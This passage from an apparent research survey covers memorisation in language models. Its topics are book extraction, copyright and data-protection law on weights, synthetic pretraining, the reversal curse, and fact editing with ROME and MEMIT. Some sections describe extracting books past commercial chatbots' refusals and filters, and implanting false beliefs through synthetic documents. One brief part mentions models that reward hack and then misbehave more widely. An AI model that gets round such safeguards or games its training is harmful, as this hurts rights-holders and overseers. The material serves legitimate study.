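Researchers had identified the main causes of verbatim memorisation before anyone tested whole books. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted training passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. By 2023, Carlini's group had shown that a model is more likely to reproduce a passage when the passage occurs more often in the training data, when the model is larger, and when the prompt contains more of the text preceding it.

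The book study fits all three findings, with some exceptions. Repetition probably explains why models memorised so much more of popular novels than of obscure ones, since fans and reviewers quote the popular ones widely online. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two stretches of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that many websites repeat. Larger models generally memorised more, but Pythia 12B could reproduce slightly more of *Sandman Slim* at the 50 per cent threshold than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B.

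For some books, the prompt made a very large difference. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prefixes. Gains levelled off at longer lengths, and some passages in other books were not recovered with any prefix. Short prompts can therefore miss a great deal of memorised text, which matters when checking whether a removal method has worked.

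How much a model memorises also depends on its developers' choices. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, which are similar in size. Newer Llama models had typically memorised more than older ones of the same size. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation, but Shilov and colleagues showed that near-duplicates can survive the usual filters.

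### Commercial chatbots

Open-weight models have few defences against extraction, while companies train their chatbots to refuse requests for copyrighted text and may filter the answers. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such safeguards prevent the extraction of whole books. They examined four commercial models in August and September 2025 and measured near-verbatim recall, the share of a book that appears in the output in long, almost unaltered stretches.

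The highest recall the researchers report for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was 95.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent for xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The safeguards did not always prevent extraction. The figures are not a ranking of the four companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model and did not try to find the maximum for any of them.

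*Harry Potter* was also unusually easy to extract. Ahmed and colleagues tried eleven books still in copyright, chosen mainly because Llama 3.1 70B had memorised them heavily, and in most experiments recall was 10 per cent or less. They recovered almost the entire text of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them from this group and two in the public domain. They told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, by which time Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chatbot. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested, so the results are of little use for estimating how much text could be extracted from today's chatbots. But they do show that a company's filters and refusals are poor evidence of what the weights contain.

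### Why it matters whether the weights are a copy

Copyright disputes over language models raise separate questions about three stages. A developer usually copies works to train a model, the finished weights may contain a copy, and the model may output one. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits, most of them about training. Until November 2025, courts had paid little attention to the weights.

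If the weights contain a copy of a novel, a company makes another copy whenever it duplicates the model, even if nobody asks for the text. This would be most serious for open-weight models. Cooper and colleagues note that users downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times from one website in May 2025 alone, and each download could count as distributing *Harry Potter*. US law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work, and a court can order the destruction of infringing copies. Whether the weights contain a copy also affects whether an output filter could settle an author's complaint.

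A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, argue that a model's weights can be a copy of its training text. On their definition, a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They distinguish memorisation from extraction, in which a user deliberately makes the model produce the text, and from regurgitation, in which the model produces it regardless of the user's intent. Memorisation happens during training, so in their view a user who extracts a passage reveals a copy that was already in the model. Their argument doesn't require locating the passage in particular weights, because any part of it that was not in the prompt must have come from the model.

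The US Copyright Office took a similar position in 2025. As Lemley and Cooper summarise it, the Office reasoned that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything contained in them is also a fixed copy. They note that the Office cited no cases in support.

Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will take a more practical approach and find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. Cooper also co-wrote the other paper, but the two positions need not conflict, because that paper addresses what the legal definition of a copy implies, while this one predicts how judges will apply it. Lemley and Cooper call this result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, discloses having represented AI companies in several of the cases under discussion, though none at the time of publication.

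The practical test is attractive because it avoids making every model a copy of everything. A model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including novels it has never seen, so a rule that counted any possibility of output as a copy would have that result. But the word "straightforward" is vague. *Harry Potter* can be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B with a few words of prompting, and would surely qualify. *Beloved* looks mostly absent with short prompts but mostly present with long ones. Cooper and colleagues report that even when a passage has a success rate of only one in 1,000, other decoding methods can often recover nearly the same words in a single attempt. Whether the same weights count as a copy might therefore depend on which prompts and decoding methods the plaintiff's expert used.

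Even if a US court found that a model contained a copy, the copy might still be fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Cooper and colleagues think this defence is strong for a model that has memorised a book but produces only new text. It is less certain for a company that sells or releases the model, because the company is distributing the copy rather than only using it internally. However, they see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones.

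In 2025, federal judges in California held that training was fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, but a court in Delaware held that it was not fair use for a legal research service to train on a competitor's material. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in the California cases had not shown that the models could output substantial parts of their books. American courts have generally rejected the broad claim that a model is a derivative work of everything used to train it, but according to Lemley and Cooper, the courts have not yet ruled on whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it.

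The book results suggest that such a ruling would have to be made work by work. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and hardly any of *Sandman Slim*, and Cooper and colleagues found large differences even between books by the same author. This variation is awkward for class actions, which can decide many authors' claims together only if those authors share the important facts.

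### Munich, London and Delhi

Two European courts ruled in November 2025 on whether a model's weights infringe copyright, and they disagreed. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. The Regional Court held that both the outputs and the model infringed copyright. According to *Lost in (incidental) memorization* (Wyczik, 2025), the court considered it enough that someone could reconstruct the lyrics from the model's parameters. The judges accepted that the European Union's exception for text and data mining could cover assembling training data, but they did not extend it to lyrics that the model had memorised. OpenAI's appeal was pending in January 2026.

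The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, in the High Court in London. The court found that the model was not itself an infringing copy, because its weights had never contained or stored an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

The two judgments concern different technologies, laws and evidence, so they may be easier to reconcile than they seem. In the Munich case, simple prompts had produced recognisable lyrics. If the test is how easily a work can be extracted, a court could find a copy in a model that outputs a chorus on request but not in one that was trained on a photograph and cannot reproduce it. The Munich court did not frame the test that way, however, and a rule that depends on whether reconstruction is possible could also cover text that only an expert could extract.

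Wyczik thinks the Munich court went too far. Wyczik argues that a copy exists only if people can perceive the work through normal use of the medium, and that a developer who aims to capture general patterns copies individual works only incidentally. EU law allows member states to permit the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material". The court rejected that defence because it read "material" as meaning another creative work. Wyczik disputes this reading, citing the directive's wording in several languages. Wyczik also objects that the court relied on fragments as short as 25 words, and asks for statistical evidence of how reliably a passage can be extracted, which measurements like those by Cooper and colleagues would provide.

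Wyczik also argues, much less convincingly, that models cannot store entire works. Wyczik bases this on Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, which would let a model with a billion parameters hold about 450 megabytes. But *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, or roughly 0.27 megabytes, so 450 megabytes could hold more than 1,600 books of that length, even without compression. The *Harry Potter* result also shows directly that a model can store a novel.

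In India, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024. The court's opening order listed four questions: whether storing ANI's material for training infringes its copyright, whether using the material to generate answers does so, whether Indian law permits the use as fair, and whether Indian courts have jurisdiction when OpenAI's servers are in the United States. None of these is directly about whether the model's weights are a copy, although a broad reading of "storing" could include them.

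### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v Google

*Copyright, AI, and the Future of Internet Search before the CJEU* (Philipp Hacker, Verfassungsblog, 2025) describes the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, had run an article about a celebrity's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Google's chatbot Gemini gave a user a detailed summary of the article, and the publisher sued. A court in Budapest then asked the Court of Justice two questions about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

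On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). One reason was that nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The case also rests on a special right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications, and Szpunar does not regard training as online use. The judges were still deliberating when his opinion appeared and are free to decide differently.

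Szpunar nevertheless said, for completeness, that the exception for text and data mining generally permits training. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that to rely on it, developers must have lawful access to the works, which excludes obvious pirate sites, and must respect an owner's machine-readable refusal. If the Court agreed, a company that trained on Books3 would have difficulty relying on the exception.

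This case is less likely to settle the legal status of the finished weights. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) gives the trained model its own heading in the discussion of training, but that whole discussion concerns questions Szpunar considers hypothetical. The introduction warns that some views on those questions are only provisional. The Court could therefore decide the dispute without saying whether a model is a copy of what it has memorised, as Hacker had predicted more than a year earlier.

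Most of Szpunar's advice concerns text that Gemini fetches from the web while preparing an answer. The publisher's right, like copyright, protects an article's wording but not its facts. Reproducing an article could infringe the right if the chatbot obtained it unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall, or if the answer reused its wording so recognisably and so fully that the reader no longer needed the original. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Szpunar also considers the provider responsible if such use is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

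Removing an article from the weights would not help with this kind of copying, because the chatbot would simply fetch the page again.

### Erasing personal data

Data-protection law covers information about identifiable people, however it is worded in a model's output. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased on certain grounds, for instance when a company has processed the data unlawfully or when someone withdraws the consent the company relied on. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. The Regulation does not mention model weights, so regulators have had to work out whether weights can contain personal data.

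Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models do not store personal data, which would mean that people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, was more cautious. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December, it held that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that regulators must examine each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly, or of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

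This resembles the practical test that Lemley and Cooper expect in copyright, but it is probably stricter, because the developer must show that the risk is insignificant. The Board gave no numerical threshold. Even with a success rate of 0.1 per cent per prompt, if a million people entered the same prefix, about 1,000 of them would receive the memorised text. A developer would also have to consider facts that the model can paraphrase, which tests of verbatim extraction miss.

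The Board says that a regulator may order a developer that trained a model on unlawfully processed data to erase the data concerned. Where that is not possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. The Board also mentions that developers can reduce the effect on the people concerned by applying techniques after training that try to remove or suppress personal data. It does not give a test for whether such a technique has worked.

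## When does training on new text produce knowledge the model can use?

Extraction tests measure whether a model can reproduce a text, which is a poor guide to whether it can answer questions about that text. A model may recite a sentence that names a person's employer and still fail when asked where that person works. Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated this in September 2023, using invented biographies similar to those in their later work on capacity. They wrote six sentences about each of 100,000 people, giving birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained small GPT-2-style models on the biographies from scratch, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, then asked the same questions about the other half.

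The models had learned the text almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where a fact began, they predicted the fact's first token more than 99 per cent of the time. But they correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the second half, and more than half of those correct answers were birth dates. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, also failed after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

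When each person had five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent. Accuracy was 41 per cent with five rewordings in the original order and 70 per cent with the original sentences in five different orders, so changing the order helped more than changing the words.

The likely reason is that everything before the employer's name in a fixed biography helps to predict it. The model can link the employer to all of that text (this birth date, then this city, then this university), and a question that gives only the person's name lacks most of those clues. Birth dates were easier because they came straight after the name. To check this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier identified the employer at most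 about 2 per cent of the time until just before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy was nearly 100 per cent as soon as the model had read the person's name.

Accuracy also depended on when the model saw the questions. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into the original training data, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6 per cent, even with only one biography per person. They recommend that developers rewrite rare but important material before pretraining, because fine-tuning afterwards is often too late. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses the same kind of biographies, also treats varied wording as necessary for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorise text.

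### Facts that work in one direction

Rewording a fact helps much less if every version presents it in the same direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description in one set of 30 facts and after it in another. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all of which kept its original order.

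The largest version of GPT-3 learned the facts in the order the training text gave them, but could almost never recall them in reverse. After training on text that put the description first, it gave the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1 per cent of the time. After training on text that put the name first, it gave the right description for a name 50.0 per cent of the time, but never the right name for a description. When given a description, it rated the correct name as no more probable than a random name from the training set. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data, to show that facts can be reversed, did not help.

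Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker because they did not know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. They also found that a model can reverse a fact when the sentence stating it is in the prompt, so the failure seems to lie in what training stores, and better reasoning alone would not fix it.

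Later work offers an explanation and some remedies. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model, training in the forward direction leaves the weights for the reverse direction at zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. The training objective also matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, compared with zero for Llama.

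These remedies may store the fact twice, once for each direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models that had learned to answer in both directions. They found little sign of one shared representation, and the evidence better fitted a separate entry for each direction. If that is right, a developer who removes "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" could leave "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" in place, so a test of removal should cover both directions.

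### Writing a large corpus from a small one

A common fact appears on the web in many wordings, orders and directions, but a fact in a company manual or a new report may appear only once. Developers can use a language model to write the missing variations, then train on them. This training is usually continued pretraining, which means more next-token prediction on running text.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, developed a method called EntiGraph and tested it on 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo listed the important people, places and concepts in each document. It then took these entities in pairs and groups of three, and wrote a text about how each pair or group was related. The researchers included the source document in the prompt to limit invention. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times the original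 number. They trained Llama 3 8B for two passes over the new corpus, mixing in ordinary web text so that the model would keep its other abilities.

The model answered 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions without seeing the documents. Training on EntiGraph's text raised its accuracy from 39.49 per cent to 56.22 per cent. Training on the original documents alone lowered accuracy below its starting level, and simple paraphrases helped far less than EntiGraph. GPT-4 scored 51.30 per cent on the same questions without the documents, so the smaller model had probably learned from the documents and not just absorbed what GPT-4 already knew.

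It may seem odd that rewriting can help when it adds no new facts. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified model in which training teaches only the relations that the text states outright. If one sentence connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model trained on both may never connect A with C. EntiGraph writes that connection out. After t rounds of writing, the share of all pairs that the model can relate is approximately

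accuracy(t) ≈ p + C × (1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ).

Here p is the share of pairs that the source relates directly. C governs how much synthetic text can add, which depends on how many pairs are linked by a chain of stated relations. Some connections appear in the synthetic text sooner than others, so μₖ is the proportion of pairs that have a chance aₖ of appearing in each round. Accuracy rises quickly and then levels off, because rewriting can't supply a relation that the source doesn't imply. The formula closely fitted the measured results up to 455 million tokens.

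### Study methods, questions and retrieval

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model choose how to rewrite each document. The model first proposes ways to study the document, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a fact to related ones or explaining a concept by analogy. It then applies each proposal separately, writing a new training text each time. In a second version, the prompt also specifies the kind of test to prepare for.

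Lin and colleagues compared this with simpler methods by training Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps on each kind of text, with about 4 billion generated words for each synthetic method. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to questions about obscure Wikipedia facts and about companies' financial filings.

| Training text | Wikipedia facts | Financial filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.42 | 6.00 |
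| Original documents, repeated | 15.92 | 10.49 |
| Paraphrases | 25.74 | 17.64 |
| Questions and answers | 47.87 | 17.16 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.33 | 26.83 |
| Active Reading, for a known type of test | 66.25 | 25.16 |
| None, but with the correct document in the prompt | 65.85 | 44.36 |

On Wikipedia facts, the trained model did as well without the document as the untrained model did with it. On financial filings it fell far short, particularly on questions that required reasoning. The last row is also a weak baseline, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 90.55 per cent on the Wikipedia questions when given the right document. Llama's original training data almost certainly included these Wikipedia pages, so training on them again mostly strengthened weak knowledge, and the Wikipedia result is less informative about entirely new facts.

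Lin and colleagues think Active Reading worked better because its wording was more varied. The synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of the test answers but were much more repetitive. The researchers then applied Active Reading to all 6 million Wikipedia articles and trained an 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, on the resulting trillion tokens of study material. WikiExpert correctly answered 23.5 per cent of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, compared with 7.3 per cent for the model before this training and 17.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B.

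The usual alternative to this training is retrieval, which adds relevant passages from the documents to the prompt. In Yang and colleagues' test, the untrained model with retrieval scored 60.35 per cent, higher than the EntiGraph model without it. Using both gave 62.60 per cent. Training alone produced about 80 per cent of the improvement that retrieval did, and took much more preparation.

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that four earlier ways of writing synthetic text, including EntiGraph and Active Reading, stopped improving before they matched retrieval, even with up to 700 million tokens. An equal mixture of documents and question-and-answer pairs kept improving and reached 67.0 per cent on the same collection of articles and books, a relative gain of 2.6 per cent over retrieval. The full method, in which each document is also written with a particular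 question in mind, beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and subject, all except Qwen3 8B on financial documents.

Han and colleagues suggest that the documents mainly teach facts, while the questions also teach the model how to recall them. In support of this, replacing half of the training documents about fictional stories with questions about medical records improved the model's answers about the stories. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that mixing questions about some people into pretraining helps a model answer questions about others. Larger models needed less rewriting. According to a fitted curve, a model with 14 billion parameters would match retrieval with 102 times the original amount of text, and one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times.

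Developers may not need an elaborate method. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used seven fixed prompts, which asked for things like key concepts, case studies and a teacher's explanation, and reports results that matched or beat EntiGraph and Active Reading with the same amount of training text. *KItCAT* (2026) trains on the original text but corrupts the input by hiding words. It scored 26.84 on questions about companies, against 22.35 for ordinary training on nine times as much paraphrased text. Like shuffling sentences, hiding words probably helps because the model can no longer rely on the exact preceding text. The two approaches also worked together.

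### Recalling an update and reasoning with it

A model that has learned from a news report that H&M left Russia may still recommend an H&M shop in Moscow. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) built the Knowledge Update Playground to test separately whether a model can recall an update and whether it can reason from it. They invented a plausible change for each of 1,000 entities, including people, companies and landmarks, and had GPT-4o write five news articles about each change. They then added real news about the same entities, bringing the total to 55.7 million tokens, and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the collection.

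In the simpler test, the model had to pick the new fact from four options. After ordinary continued pretraining, Llama did so 41.5 per cent of the time when prompted to recall relevant information first. When the old fact was among the options, Llama chose the new one only 17.3 per cent of the time and the old one 67.2 per cent. Li and Goyal improved on this by placing some of the model's own earlier text about the entity before each article during training, so that the model would connect the update with what it had already learned. Llama then chose the new fact 45.1 per cent of the time and the old one 45.4 per cent. With retrieval, it chose the new fact 82.2 per cent of the time.

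The reasoning test consisted of 60 questions that never named the entity, such as a request for a list of events that a company still sponsors. Li and Goyal used only entities for which both models had already chosen the right option in the simpler test. Only 0.3 to 3.0 per cent of answers reflected the new fact, depending on the model and training method, while 78 to 85 per cent reflected the old fact and the rest reflected neither. Some of the answers that reflected neither may have been correct, because a good list could leave the entity out. The large share of outdated answers is therefore stronger evidence of failure than the small share of updated ones.

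Retrieval performed poorly here too, because a question that doesn't name the entity gives the search little information for finding the right passages. Answers reflected the new fact in 16.8 per cent of cases with the passages the search found, and in 69.6 per cent when Li and Goyal supplied the right ones. Training a model on a replacement for outdated information usually leaves the old fact in the weights, where it often still determines the answer.

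### How deep do implanted facts go?

Models can do much better than this when trained on far more text about each fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false statements, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each statement, they described a world where it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences, and had a language model write news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in that world. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using an adapter.

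They use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from ordinary pretraining, and tested 24 false facts in several ways. Most of the models used the false fact in tasks that never mentioned it, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The models also usually kept to it when the prompt warned that their training had included something false, and through four rounds of argument with another model. Giving a reasoning model more time to think made almost no difference. A model given the false fact only in its prompt also used it in tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Calculated edits to the weights, the subject of the next section, did badly throughout.

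Training was less effective at implanting implausible claims. Models trained to state that gravity follows an inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. Slocum and colleagues also trained classifiers on a smaller model's internal states to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of five about earlier events. Detection doesn't prove that a model treats a statement as false, because a classifier may respond to traces of the synthetic documents' style, such as their unusually frequent use of words expressing surprise.

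The contrast with Li and Goyal's results probably has several causes. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of times more documents per fact and a model about nine times larger, and their documents described many consequences of the fact. In some tests where the model seemed to reason, it may therefore have been recalling consequences it had already read. Even so, they found that varied documents led to better generalisation than paraphrases of the original description, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments would suggest.

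Implanting an attitude seems harder than implanting an isolated fact. Models that learn to reward hack, exploiting flaws in their training tasks to score well without doing them as intended, can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Slocum and colleagues had warned that their own results covered isolated facts and might not extend to values or large systems of connected beliefs.

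### False answers and leaks

Teaching a model new facts can make its other answers less reliable. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues found that models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts consistent with their existing knowledge. As the models learned the unfamiliar facts, they became more likely to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as if they were true. The form of the training text also affects how reliable a model's answers are. When Yang and colleagues asked for longer summaries of articles the models could not see, a model trained on the original articles added many false claims and few important true ones. The EntiGraph model added more true claims, with only a small increase in false ones.

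A new fact can also leak into answers where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, trained models on short texts that each ended in one of twelve keywords, repeating the experiment separately for 1,320 texts. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion. After learning it, a model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as

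priming = average of [P_after(keyword | prompt) ÷ P_before(keyword | prompt)],

where the average runs over prompts on the same general theme, such as other questions about colour, and P is the probability that the model gives the keyword before or after training. A score of 1 means that the probabilities have not changed on average.

The best predictor of leakage was the keyword's probability before training. Leakage was common when the model had given it a probability below about one in 1,000 in the new text, and there was very little above that level. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after a model had trained on a text only three times. Placing the same text in the prompt caused much less leakage than training on it.

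Sun and colleagues reduced leakage in two ways. First, they rewrote the 48 texts that had leaked most so that intermediate explanations led up to the surprising word. This cut the median priming score by 75 per cent in PaLM 2 and by about half in Gemma and Llama. Second, they discarded the largest 8 per cent of the changes to the weights. This reduced priming by a median of 96 per cent in PaLM 2 without making the model worse at predicting Wikipedia text, though they could not explain why it worked. Slocum and colleagues found that their models brought up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. They dealt with this by mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a marker in front of each synthetic document.

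Both of Sun and colleagues' methods preserved what they call memorisation, which they measured by the probability of the keyword after its original text. Allen-Zhu and Li's models would have passed that test, yet they answered almost every question incorrectly. It is therefore unclear how much usable knowledge a model keeps when a developer suppresses the leaks.

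## Can a single fact be changed by editing the weights directly?

Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 documents to implant one false fact. Knowledge editing tries to get the same effect by calculating a small change to chosen weights that makes the model give a new answer about one subject. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one matrix in one layer.

### Choosing a layer

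Editing methods represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduces ROME, a method that builds on the view of MLP layers as lookup tables. It treats the vector that enters the layer's second matrix, W, as a subject's key, k, and the product Wk as its value, v. If the columns of K are all the keys and those of V are the matching values, then WK ≈ V. W stores all the pairs together, so no fact has its own entry.

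Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and a program records every internal vector. In the second, the program adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so the model has trouble identifying the building. The third run has the same noise, but the program restores one recorded vector. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that vector probably carries information needed to recall the fact.

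"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Adding noise to the subject's name cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 percentage points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, across about ten neighbouring layers, recovered 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention outputs in the same way recovered 1.6. Restoring either kind of output in a single layer had almost no effect, so the result points to a band of middle layers rather than one layer.

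### Calculating the edit

Suppose an editor wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME computes the key for "Space Needle", k\*, as an average over short random texts that end with the name. With the model's weights still unchanged, it then uses gradient descent to find a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when v\* replaces the layer's normal output. A second term in the objective discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a".

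The new matrix Ŵ must return v\* for k\* and disturb the other pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk\* = v\*.

Meng and colleagues assume that W was already the best fit to the old pairs, which means that WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ (here a column vector) gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, so

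Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ.

Putting this into Ŵk\* = v\* gives

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) ÷ ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix gives now. The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Nobody has a list of the model's real keys, so ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text.

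A two-by-two example shows what happens to other keys. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W maps every key to itself, and let the edit map (1, 0) to (0, 1) instead. Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |

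The key (0, 1) does not overlap with the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (1, 1) does overlap, so its value changes even though the edit was not meant to change it. In general, the value for a key k changes by Λ multiplied by the overlap between k and C⁻¹k\*.

No formula could have kept the values of both other keys unchanged. Since (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), its value must be the sum of their values. If the sample behind C had also contained nine copies of (1, 1), ROME would have protected that key better. The edited matrix would then return (0.9, 1.1) for (1, 1), but (0.9, 0.1) for (0, 1). Real keys have thousands of coordinates, which leaves much more room to change one value without disturbing others, though one matrix also has to hold values for a great many subjects.

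### One edit, then thousands

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their collection of 21,919 false statements. They inserted 7,500 of these statements into GPT-2 XL, each into a fresh copy of the model. The edited model rated the new answer as more probable than the true one in practically every case, and in 96.4 per cent of cases when they reworded the prompt. They also asked about similar subjects for which the old answer was correct. The model preferred the correct answer 75.4 per cent of the time, down from 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did equally well on the original prompts but reduced accuracy on the similar subjects to 40.4 per cent.

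The edited models also generated made-up supporting details. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text saying he had invented the first vaccine.

ROME handles one fact at a time. The same group's next method, MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates one change for a whole batch:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

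K₁ holds the keys of the new facts, R holds the differences between their target and current values, and C₀ is the estimate for existing keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how much those keys count. This formula minimises the total error across old and new pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that any new pair is stored exactly. In the two-by-two example, equal weights would make (1, 0) return the compromise (0.5, 0.5).

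MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. It first computes the vector needed after layer 8 for each fact. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the necessary change, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9 per cent of the edited prompts and 88.6 per cent of the reworded ones. Accuracy on similar subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent.

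ROME's performance began to deteriorate at 32 successive single-fact edits to GPT-J. By 10,000 edits, it scored about 50 per cent on all three measures. Each measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answers, so random ranking would give roughly the same score.

### Tracing is a poor guide to where to edit

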